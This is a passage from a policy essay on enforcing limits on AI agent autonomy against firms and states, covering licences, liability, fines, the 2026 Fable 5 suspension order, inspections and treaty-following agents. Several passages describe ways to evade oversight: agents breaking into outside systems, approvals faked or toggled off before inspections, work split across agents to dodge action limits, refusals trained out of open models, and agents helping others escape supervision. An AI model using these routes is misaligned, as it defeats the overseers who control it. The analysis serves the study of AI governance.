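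An accident may be over in hours, but a deliberately secret project has to run for months to gain a lead, which gives its staff time to talk or make mistakes. Its agents might also break into somebody else's system against their owner's wishes, as OpenAI's did, and expose the project. The less closely a defector supervises its agents, the less it can prevent this.

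## Enforcing a limit against a firm

A government has strong powers over a company on its own territory. It can require a licence or an audit before a system runs, order the company to stop during a violation, and impose a fine afterwards. Courts can award damages to people the system harmed.

Enforcement tools that apply before harm occurs suit an autonomy limit best, because a company may gain from cheating long before anyone gets hurt. They also require officials to know the most about what companies are doing. Fines and damages require less knowledge, but they work only if the prospect of paying deters companies from cheating.

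### Licences and audits

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes licensing tiers based on how many of three properties a system has to a strong degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By strong intelligence he means matching human experts. Developers of systems in the upper tiers would have to submit a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the system's risks stay below an agreed level.

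| Strong in | Before training | Before release | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing | Ordinary |
| One | Nothing | A safety case for some uses | Ordinary |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits | Ordinary |
| All three | The authority's approval of a safety plan | A stricter safety case and a kill switch that nobody can remove | Strict |

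Systems above Aguirre's compute caps would be illegal. If the payroll firm's agents ran on a leading general model, they would probably fall in the bottom row even with both approvers in place, because approvals that somebody could easily remove don't reduce a system's autonomy under his definition.

China already reviews models before release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, every generative AI service open to the public there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as proof that prior review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But the Chinese review covers services for the public, so it does not cover agents that a company uses only for its own research. The United States has only a voluntary version. Under an executive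 order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to trusted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

A company could switch off human approvals the day after it received a licence, but the government could then withdraw the licence. Officials could also make the licence conditional on measures such as signed approval records or resident inspectors.

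### What the current laws cover

None of the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models) limits how far a system may act without a person involved. Most require developers to publish plans and report accidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions autonomy most directly. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The risk counts only if one incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that large developers must publish a framework for managing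 such risks and a transparency report before releasing a model, but a developer could meet these requirements and still run thousands of unsupervised agents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that got into a statistics portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would probably not count on that ground. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which Graylin and Rosenwasser list with California's law as requiring incident reports.

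The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum is also $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

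The EU's AI Act has higher fines. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents, and regulators have been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. What developers must report depends on how regulators interpret the definition of a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

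Article 14 is the closest the EU's AI Act comes to a rule on autonomy. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty applies only to a list of uses, and the EU has postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, the stage at which automated AI research happens.

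In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to internal controls and an outside auditor. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that broke it would risk only embarrassment.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

Someone who sues a company for damages must usually prove that it was careless. Aguirre would remove this requirement for systems that are strong in all three of his properties. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst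 cases.

Developers could return to ordinary liability through a *safe harbour* by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. A small system would be one at least ten times below the proposed compute caps, and a credible estimate would be enough to prove it. For the other four criteria, a government agency or an auditor it had approved would review the developer's safety case. A system would count as passive only if it could do very little without direct human control "even under modest modification", so an agent that only waits for approval would not qualify.

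Aguirre wants liability to come first because legislators can act on it quickly. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers, he says, are already liable for damage they cause, and a short statute could raise the standard. But he writes in the main text of *Keep the Future Human* that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks, and that licensing should eventually take over.

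Liability can deter a company that no inspector has ever visited, because the company works out what carelessness will cost it. Suppose the payroll firm pays its two approvers a total of $200,000 a year. Dismissing them would raise the chance of a faulty release from 1% to 4% a year, and such a release would cost customers $10 million. If the firm had to pay for the whole loss, dismissing the approvers would save $200,000 a year but add $300,000 a year to its expected liability, so it would keep them.

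Small changes reverse the result. If customers could trace only half of such losses to the firm's software, the added cost would be $150,000, and the firm would save money by dismissing the approvers. The same happens if every loss can be traced but the firm owns only $5 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. A start-up that runs powerful agents on rented chips could easily be one.

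The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found, argues in a summary of its proposed legislation that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. Its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would remove that burden by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm if their training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. But victims would still have to show that an AI model caused the harm, which is difficult if the agent carried no identifier and its owner kept no logs.

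The bill covers only disasters, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. None of the 2026 incidents described above is known to have come near that scale.

Both proposals also place strict liability on a party that does not control supervision. The payroll firm decides whether a person reads each release, but the model bill exempts companies that merely use a model, and Aguirre exempts end users. The developer could make approvals harder to switch off, but it would not know whether the firm's approvers read the releases. Ordinary negligence law would still apply to the payroll firm, with the usual burden of proof.

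Liability is much better suited to accidents than to an AI race. A company that uses unsupervised agents to gain a year's lead in AI research breaks the limit from the first day, but it may injure nobody who could sue. If that lead later ends in the kind of disaster Aguirre fears, the damages may exceed everything the company owns, and there may be no working court to award them.

### Insurance

Legislators could deal with judgment-proof companies by requiring insurance for a licence. If the payroll firm had to insure the full $10 million loss, a premium that matched the risk would be $100,000 a year with the approvers and $400,000 without them. The firm would keep the approvers even though it owns only $5 million.

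The insurer would then have a reason to check whether anyone still read the releases, and it could demand the signed records and planted faults that a government inspector might use. It would also have the same difficulty detecting nominal approval. If it could not tell careful approvers from careless ones, it would charge their firms the same, and the careful firm would pay for a review that earned it no discount.

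Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI catastrophes have produced none. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, a kind of risk insurers try to avoid or exclude. The model bill's findings describe harm on a scale that no victim or business customer could "absorb or insure against".

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, is a partial model for enforcing limits on AI developers. It requires plant operators to buy insurance, makes all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its policy covers, and caps the total they owe. AI developers could set up a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others. With a cap, however, the public bears any losses above it.

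Insurance would do little about a secret violation that hurts nobody, because no one would file a claim. If a company had lied about its supervision, its insurer might refuse to pay, which would leave victims worse off unless the law made the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the company.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU is about to apply a milder kind of strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. An injured person need not prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

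The directive helps claimants when the cause of the harm is hidden. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The Amsterdam judges did something similar when they counted Uber's silence against it. In very complex cases, the directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

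Only individuals can claim under the new rules, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If an unreviewed release from the payroll firm underpaid 10,000 workers, their loss would be purely financial and the directive would not cover it. The directive also sets no limit on how much a product may do by itself. Running unsupervised without harming anyone does not make an agent defective, although a missing safeguard could help a claimant after an accident.

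The Future of Life Institute has drafted a second model bill (2026) that would bring a similar approach to American states by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

### The size of a fine

A government can fine a firm before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap for a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

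The company will compare the $1.5 billion fine with what it expects to gain, allowing for the chance that it won't be caught. If regulators catch one violation in five, the expected fine is $300 million. A company that cares only about money would break the rule for any gain above that. If it expected to gain $1 billion, it would come out $700 million ahead on average.

Regulators would have to catch more than two in three violations for a $1.5 billion fine to outweigh a $1 billion gain. The fine would not deter a violation worth $10 billion even if they caught every one, because the company could pay it and keep $8.5 billion. If the chance of being caught were one in five, making the company hand over its gain as well as the fine would raise the largest gain deterred only from $300 million to $375 million, because the company would still keep everything in the other four cases.

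| Penalty | Chance that it falls on a violator | Expected cost | Enough to deter a $1 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 1 in 5 | $300 million | No |
| The same fine, paid five years later | 1 in 5 | about $120 million | No |
| Fine of 7% of turnover | 1 in 5 | $700 million | No |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 3 in 5 | $900 million | No |
| Loss of licence for a year, costing $25 billion | 1 in 5 | $5 billion | Yes |
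| The same loss of licence, if regulators impose it on one violator in ten that they catch | 1 in 50 | $500 million | No |

The second row assumes that the company can earn 20% a year on money it has not yet paid. The 7% in the third row is the AI Act's top rate, which applies to practices the Act bans. If the EU added unsupervised AI research to those practices, the fine for the invented company would rise to $3.5 billion.

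The threat of losing its licence deters a company far more than any of these fines, provided the company believes it. A government may hesitate to close a company whose models its own armed forces and hospitals use. If the company thinks regulators would revoke a licence in only one proven case in ten, most of the deterrence disappears. Shorter suspensions may work better because officials are more willing to impose them.

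Personal liability can deter an executive when a fine on the company does not. Suppose she owns 0.1% of the company. Her share of the $1 billion gain is $1 million and her share of the expected fine is $300,000, so she also expects to gain from the violation. Adding a personal fine of $10 million with the same one-in-five chance would raise her expected loss to $2.3 million. For this to work, the law would have to stop the company or its insurer from reimbursing her. A prison sentence avoids that problem because nobody else can serve it for her.

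Personal liability would also affect the engineers and managers below her, who might refuse to take part or might record who gave the order. Aguirre favours it partly because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that are "inconsequential" to AI companies. But his version requires proof of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, which would be hard to show where approvals look real on paper.

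These calculations assume that a company weighs only expected gains and penalties, but real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and their future relations with the government. The calculations are therefore too pessimistic about deterring ordinary companies. They may be too optimistic about deterring a company that expects to reach a decisive lead, because fines matter little to a company that expects to become too powerful to punish.

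### The order to suspend Fable 5

Fines arrive late, so a government also needs a way to stop a violation in progress. The fastest known stop order against an AI company came in June 2026, in a dispute about hacking rather than autonomy. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

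At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

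The Commerce Department could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department can skip the public consultation required for a new rule, and that it had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic's customers lost the model the same evening, while OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score and the drivers who sued Uber also waited years for theirs.

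The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied to every foreign national. Export law covers the "release" of technology, but a user who queries a model never sees its parameters or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later.

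The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor weaknesses. In later tests, it found that much weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The tests were not independent, but the government would have needed to answer them if it had been required to justify its order to a judge.

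The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the dispute. American customers lost access although the order did not mention them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how allied governments that were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems lost access too. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught foreign customers to distrust American AI, and they note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day. Z.ai must have prepared that release beforehand, so the timing is weak evidence of a reaction. The broader worry is sound, because no stop order can reach customers who switch to a downloaded model.

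The government got lasting commitments from the episode. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises, so Anthropic now works under something close to a licence, though no statute sets out its terms.

The Fable 5 order is a poor guide to stopping a secret violation. Anthropic obeyed at once, and anyone could see whether its public service was still running. An order against unsupervised research agents would apply to machines inside the company, where a firm could report that it had stopped and secretly continue. The June order did not cover that kind of use, since Anthropic's American employees could still run both models.

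Aguirre suggests enforcing a stop order through hardware. Chips could be built to run only a fixed amount of work before they need fresh permission from an outside "governor", which would withhold it if a company broke the rules. The company could not ignore this as it could a written order. But withholding permission would also stop supervised agents and customers' work on the same chips.

### Knowing the customer

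A company that loses its licence could rent chips under another name. Banks must find out who their customers are and who owns them, and legislators could place a similar *know-your-customer* duty on cloud providers. A provider would check the identity of anyone who rented a large number of chips and report suspicious customers. This would make it harder for an operator to stay below an inspection threshold by dividing its agents among 101 companies, because the provider would have to ask who owned each company.

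Anthropic cannot sort its users by nationality, which shows how far the industry is from checking who all its customers are. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already verify the identity of small groups of selected users before giving them advanced hacking tools, and can withdraw that access. Extending such checks to every customer would mean collecting sensitive data, such as nationality and employer, from millions of people. A threshold based on the number of chips would exempt most of them from these checks.

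A provider may also know its customer without knowing who is using the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that requests can come from internal tools and autonomous agents that a customer has built into its own systems.

In January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The Act would give an order like the one in June a firmer legal basis. But export law concerns foreigners, so it cannot limit what an American company's agents do at home for their American owners. A domestic autonomy limit would need its own statute, including the power to order a stop.

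Even a complete customer register would show only who rents the chips, and a customer unwilling to prove that people supervise its agents could look for a provider in a country that does not require that proof.

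## Enforcing a limit against a state

A government can order a company on its territory to stop, but it cannot order another state to. An accused state also controls the relevant buildings, records and witnesses. Other states have only the powers it granted them by treaty and whatever pressure they are willing to apply from outside.

### Why states accept or refuse inspections

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side must see enough of the other's activity to judge whether it complies, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow the access the other needs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI and begins with a negotiation in which the two sides never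 agreed on how much access to allow.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, given that inspectors could also spy. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

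The difference between three and seven inspections was substantial. Suppose that a country has 100 suspicious tremors a year and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who pick sites at random have a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site in three visits, and a 53% chance in seven.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when states agree on a ban without inspections. It forbids developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union joined but kept running a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from a scientist who fled to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted it in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection scheme, arguing that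 it would not catch cheats and could expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

Verifying a limit on AI autonomy, like verifying a ban on biological weapons, requires a close look at how equipment is used. The same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors have to examine the work to learn which is intended. For an autonomy limit, they need access to screens, messages and staff, which reveals far more than a count of chips. A state may therefore refuse even the minimum access that verification requires.

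Daley worries most that solving one part of this problem makes another part worse. Better AI tools for reading records would help inspectors find violations, but would also help them infer secrets that the records don't state directly. If the two sides respond by restricting what inspectors may see, some doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

He thinks that states might accept a more modest bargain, in which they warn each other about large training runs and neither gives up anything. Each would avoid a panicked effort to catch up after a rival's surprise. This works only if neither side expects a small lead to last, because if a lead could become permanent, the leader would lose by giving warning.

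President Trump reasoned similarly after meeting President Xi Jinping of China in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI proposal, estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Both figures are rough, but a leader who believes the lead is a year or more has more to protect than one who believes it is six months.

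### Steps from a question to a strike

The most concrete plan for responding to violations is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The draft would ban large training runs and some research to prevent superintelligence. It does not specifically ban unsupervised agents, so negotiators would have to adapt it to an autonomy limit. Its drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses. But the draft sets deadlines, so readers can estimate how long a response would take.

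The mildest step is consultation. Any member may raise a concern, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. An innocent state could clear up much of the concern in that time, for instance by showing that it employs enough reviewers for the agents it runs. But the notice would also let a guilty state hide some violations, since it could switch human approvals back on in seconds, even though it could not move a large data centre in five days.

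If doubts remain, the member can ask a new international agency for a challenge inspection. A council of 15 states decides by majority, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. If the council approves, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These searches would catch a lorry full of chips, but would not stop an administrator inside from deleting logs.

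The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council raises the number. If a country had 100 buildings that might hide agents, inspectors would need five years to visit each once. A tip from an insider or an intelligence agency would narrow the search, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments must also be willing to request inspections, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection, though that treaty allows them to.

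A council that finds a violation can demand that the state give up AI hardware, but the state has to cooperate or someone has to take the chips by force. Other states can act on their own by refusing to sell it new chips or rent it computing power abroad. The United States already does both to China without any treaty. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A country cannot deter a violation by threatening a penalty it already imposes, but it could offer to relax that penalty in return for compliance.

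The drafters expect trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans to come before any violence. These measures would hurt both sides if used against China or the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures against the November rules while its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. American chip and weapons makers use these materials. A small country has nothing comparable to withhold, so sanctions would hurt it much more than it could hurt the countries imposing them.

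Beyond sanctions, the draft permits sabotage through hacking, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but a state with backups could restore its software and continue its work. The draft allows all these measures only as a last resort, except in emergencies. A state that uses them must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the other government. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

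A single member may take these steps if it has "credible evidence", and the council reviews the action afterwards. This saves time but lets one government decide for itself that the evidence is good enough.

### The legal case against force

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would also allow a state to act just before an attack that is plainly about to happen. The draft relies on Article 51 to claim that the speed and scale of the threat from superintelligence may justify striking first. But a country that lets its AI agents work unsupervised has not attacked anyone, and if the danger is that it may have a decisive lead in a year, the threat is hardly imminent.

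The nearest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter, and the United States, Israel's ally, voted in favour.

The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against a threat to peace. But its permanent members include the United States and China, the two countries best able to run very large numbers of agents, and either could veto action against itself. The draft tries to avoid this problem by having the states that join consent to military action in advance, though this would not cover states that never join. Consent can make foreign military action lawful, but lawyers dispute whether a state can give it years ahead and in such general terms. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with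 it.

Supporters of the draft could reply that a law against striking first makes no sense if waiting means everyone dies. That is a serious argument for changing the law if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but it does little to justify bombing a data centre because nobody reviews its agents' work. Unsupervised AI research comes closest to the danger they have in mind, but it is also among the hardest violations to prove.

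The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in any of them could do far more harm than the violation. In practice, governments could credibly threaten force only against weaker states.

### The power of the enforcers

Unequal enforcement worries people who fear that a few governments would use the rules to dominate everyone else. MIRI's *International Agreement* would start with an executive council of the United States and China and let other powerful states join later. If the two members had to agree on every decision, each could block a finding that it had broken the rules while they jointly policed the rest of the world. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, while the two leaders would keep theirs.

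The proposal acknowledges that governments could misuse the power to control AI infrastructure centrally, monitor training runs and track researchers. It argues that the present course is worse because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. To limit misuse, it suggests joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness. The argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely and expects AI to remain a powerful but ordinary technology. On that view, the agreement would concentrate power to prevent a concentration that might never arise.

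An autonomy limit would make it easier to abuse enforcement, because the evidence about compliance is so ambiguous. A powerful state could accuse a rival's reviewers of approving AI decisions without considering them, and the rival might be unable to prove otherwise. If the accuser then destroyed the rival's data centre, a later finding that the strike was unjustified would not undo the damage.

Negotiators could reduce this danger by matching the penalty to the quality of the evidence. They could allow severe penalties only for facts that inspectors can establish reliably, such as undeclared chips or a refusal to admit an inspection team, and respond to doubts about supervision with closer monitoring. But a state that faked its approvals well would face only mild consequences.

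### How long a response would take

The draft's deadlines cover only six days of the process. The other periods below are invented, except the detection time, which is a little longer than the 83 days it took the Australian government to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal.

| Stage | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Others detect signs of a violation | 90 | 90 |
| The accused state explains itself | 5 | 95 |
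| The council votes for an inspection | 2 | 97 |
| The state admits inspectors | 1 | 98 |
| Inspectors work and report | 14 | 112 |
| The council decides that there was a violation | 7 | 119 |
| Inspectors remove the chips | 30 | 149 |

Whether 149 days is too long depends on how quickly the defector gains. One way to measure its lead is in days of ordinary progress, the time a country obeying the limit would need to catch up at its normal pace. If unsupervised agents make research 25% faster, 149 days of cheating give a lead of 149 × 0.25, or about 37 days. In the last row of the next table, research starts at normal speed and doubles in speed every 90 days, as it might if agents kept improving their successors.

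| Effect of removing supervision | Lead after 59 days | Lead after 149 days | Lead after 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs 25% faster | 15 days | 37 days | 91 days |
| Research runs three times as fast | 118 days | 298 days | 730 days |
| Research speed doubles every 90 days | 16 days | 130 days | 1,664 days |

The 59-day column shows a violation that an insider reports on the first day. In the slowest case, a year of undetected cheating gains about three months, too little for a country that was a year behind to take first place. In the compounding case, the gain is barely noticeable after two months but exceeds four and a half years after twelve. A slow response is tolerable if the first row is right but disastrous if the last one is, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The last row is an extreme assumption, since researchers would probably run short of chips for experiments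 long before research had doubled in speed four times.

Governments have often taken much longer than 59 days to act on their suspicions. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new missile. The two countries argued until the United States left the treaty in 2019, which removed the limit for both. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences will be. That would shorten arguments about penalties, but not about whether a breach took place.

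A violator can also start again after it has stopped. In arms control, *breakout time* is the time a state would need to produce a weapon after deciding to ignore the rules. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen that time from a few months to about a year by limiting Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment centrifuges. Under an autonomy limit, a state that keeps its chips and agents has a breakout time of seconds, because it only has to change a setting.

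Suppose a state switches off human approvals for 90 days until someone asks about it, restores them for the 22 days until the inspectors leave, and then switches them off again. If the inspectors never find proof, the state would break the rule about 80% of the time. To stop this, the council would have to make a physical change, such as removing chips, or keep inspectors on the site permanently.

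MIRI's researchers acknowledge a similar weakness in their own plan, which leaves existing chips in use under supervision. If governments instead scrapped the chips and dismantled the supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of today's AI. They warn that controlling training would no longer be enough if an existing model could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. In that case, they write, controls on running models "would require more invasive measures". A limit on autonomy would need controls on running models from the beginning.

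A state could also leave the treaty openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The draft from If Anyone Builds It requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. But a government that has decided to exceed the limits may keep the chips. Other members could then use the same measures against it as before it left.

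### States that never signed

Some states would never join a treaty limiting AI autonomy, just as India, Israel and Pakistan did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. A country that never promised to supervise its AI agents does not break the treaty by running them unsupervised. It also has no treaty duty to admit inspectors, answer questions or protect whistleblowers.

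To put pressure on a state that stays out, members would have to rely on its need for their technology. Under the draft agreement, they would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members but could trade with each other under the agency's monitoring, which would give states a reason to join. MIRI's researchers expect that the United States and China together could draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. They estimate that if only those two agreed and nothing restrained others, the next competitor would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

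Refusing to supply chips to a country works best when it has few already. A non-member that already had 10,000 H100s could run well over a thousand agents even on the lowest estimate, and its chips would keep working for years. It could also sell unsupervised work to firms in member states over the internet, in the same way that Chinese firms have used American chips in third countries. Members would need to forbid their own firms to buy such services, but would have trouble recognising them, because a finished report gives little sign of whether a person supervised the agent that wrote it.

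Daley notes that any agreement between the United States and China would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services. Those states have a strong bargaining position because they could attract data centres by offering looser rules.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

All these measures act on governments, but *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by LawAI, proposes acting on the AI agents instead. A treaty-following agent obeys its operator but refuses instructions that would breach a particular treaty. The idea extends earlier work on agents that follow domestic law. The article calls such a treaty an *AI-guiding treaty* because its text serves as an instruction to the agent as well as an agreement between governments.

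Suppose a treaty allows an AI agent 100 consequential actions before a person must review its work, and an official tells the agent to continue past the hundredth without a review. An ordinary agent would continue, while a treaty-following agent would stop and ask for approval. If the other government could be sure that all the official's agents followed the treaty, it would not need to read every instruction he gave them.

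The agent has to interpret the treaty, which may be vague about what counts as consequential. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or having the parties write special rules and appoint a tribunal to settle disputes. It also favours making a state legally responsible for what its agents do, so a government could not blame a breach on the software.

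The proposal would let verifiers partly replace checks for human supervision with checks of which model ran, if the two sides had tested a treaty-following model together. It is very hard to tell from a data centre's records whether a person supervised an agent, but verifiers may be able to tell which model ran there by repeating a sample of its work.

The agent would still need signed messages to verify whether an approval came from a person. An operator could also split a job among fifty agents, each of which stopped at its own limit, and pass their results to the next fifty.

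The larger weakness is that a defector can use different agents. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with a small amount of extra training. A state could run treaty-following agents in its declared data centres, where inspectors rerun samples of the work, and run altered agents on hidden chips. The article calls agents without such restraints "lawless". It presents its framework as a way for states to make credible commitments if several technical and legal problems can be solved. The framework does not let one state control another's software.

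The article also does not cover agents deployed by private companies, although companies do most of the leading AI research. A government could close this gap by requiring domestic companies to use treaty-following agents. Its inspectors would then face the same problem of identifying which models the companies ran.

Treaty-following agents would be most useful to a government that wants to comply with a treaty but doubts that all its officials will. They might also prevent violations that nobody ordered, since a well-designed agent would refuse to help another agent evade supervision. Neither benefit depends on the rival government being honest.

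### The United States and China

The two governments came closer to discussing such commitments in the autumn of 2026, though they have agreed to very little in writing. After the September summit in Washington, each issued its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version is nearly identical but says "AI" throughout. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.)

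The channel could be the first step in enforcing a limit, because it gives each side someone to ask about a worrying event. But neither statement contains a limit that anyone could break, and Trump said the same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The next round was due that month, but it is unclear whether it took place.

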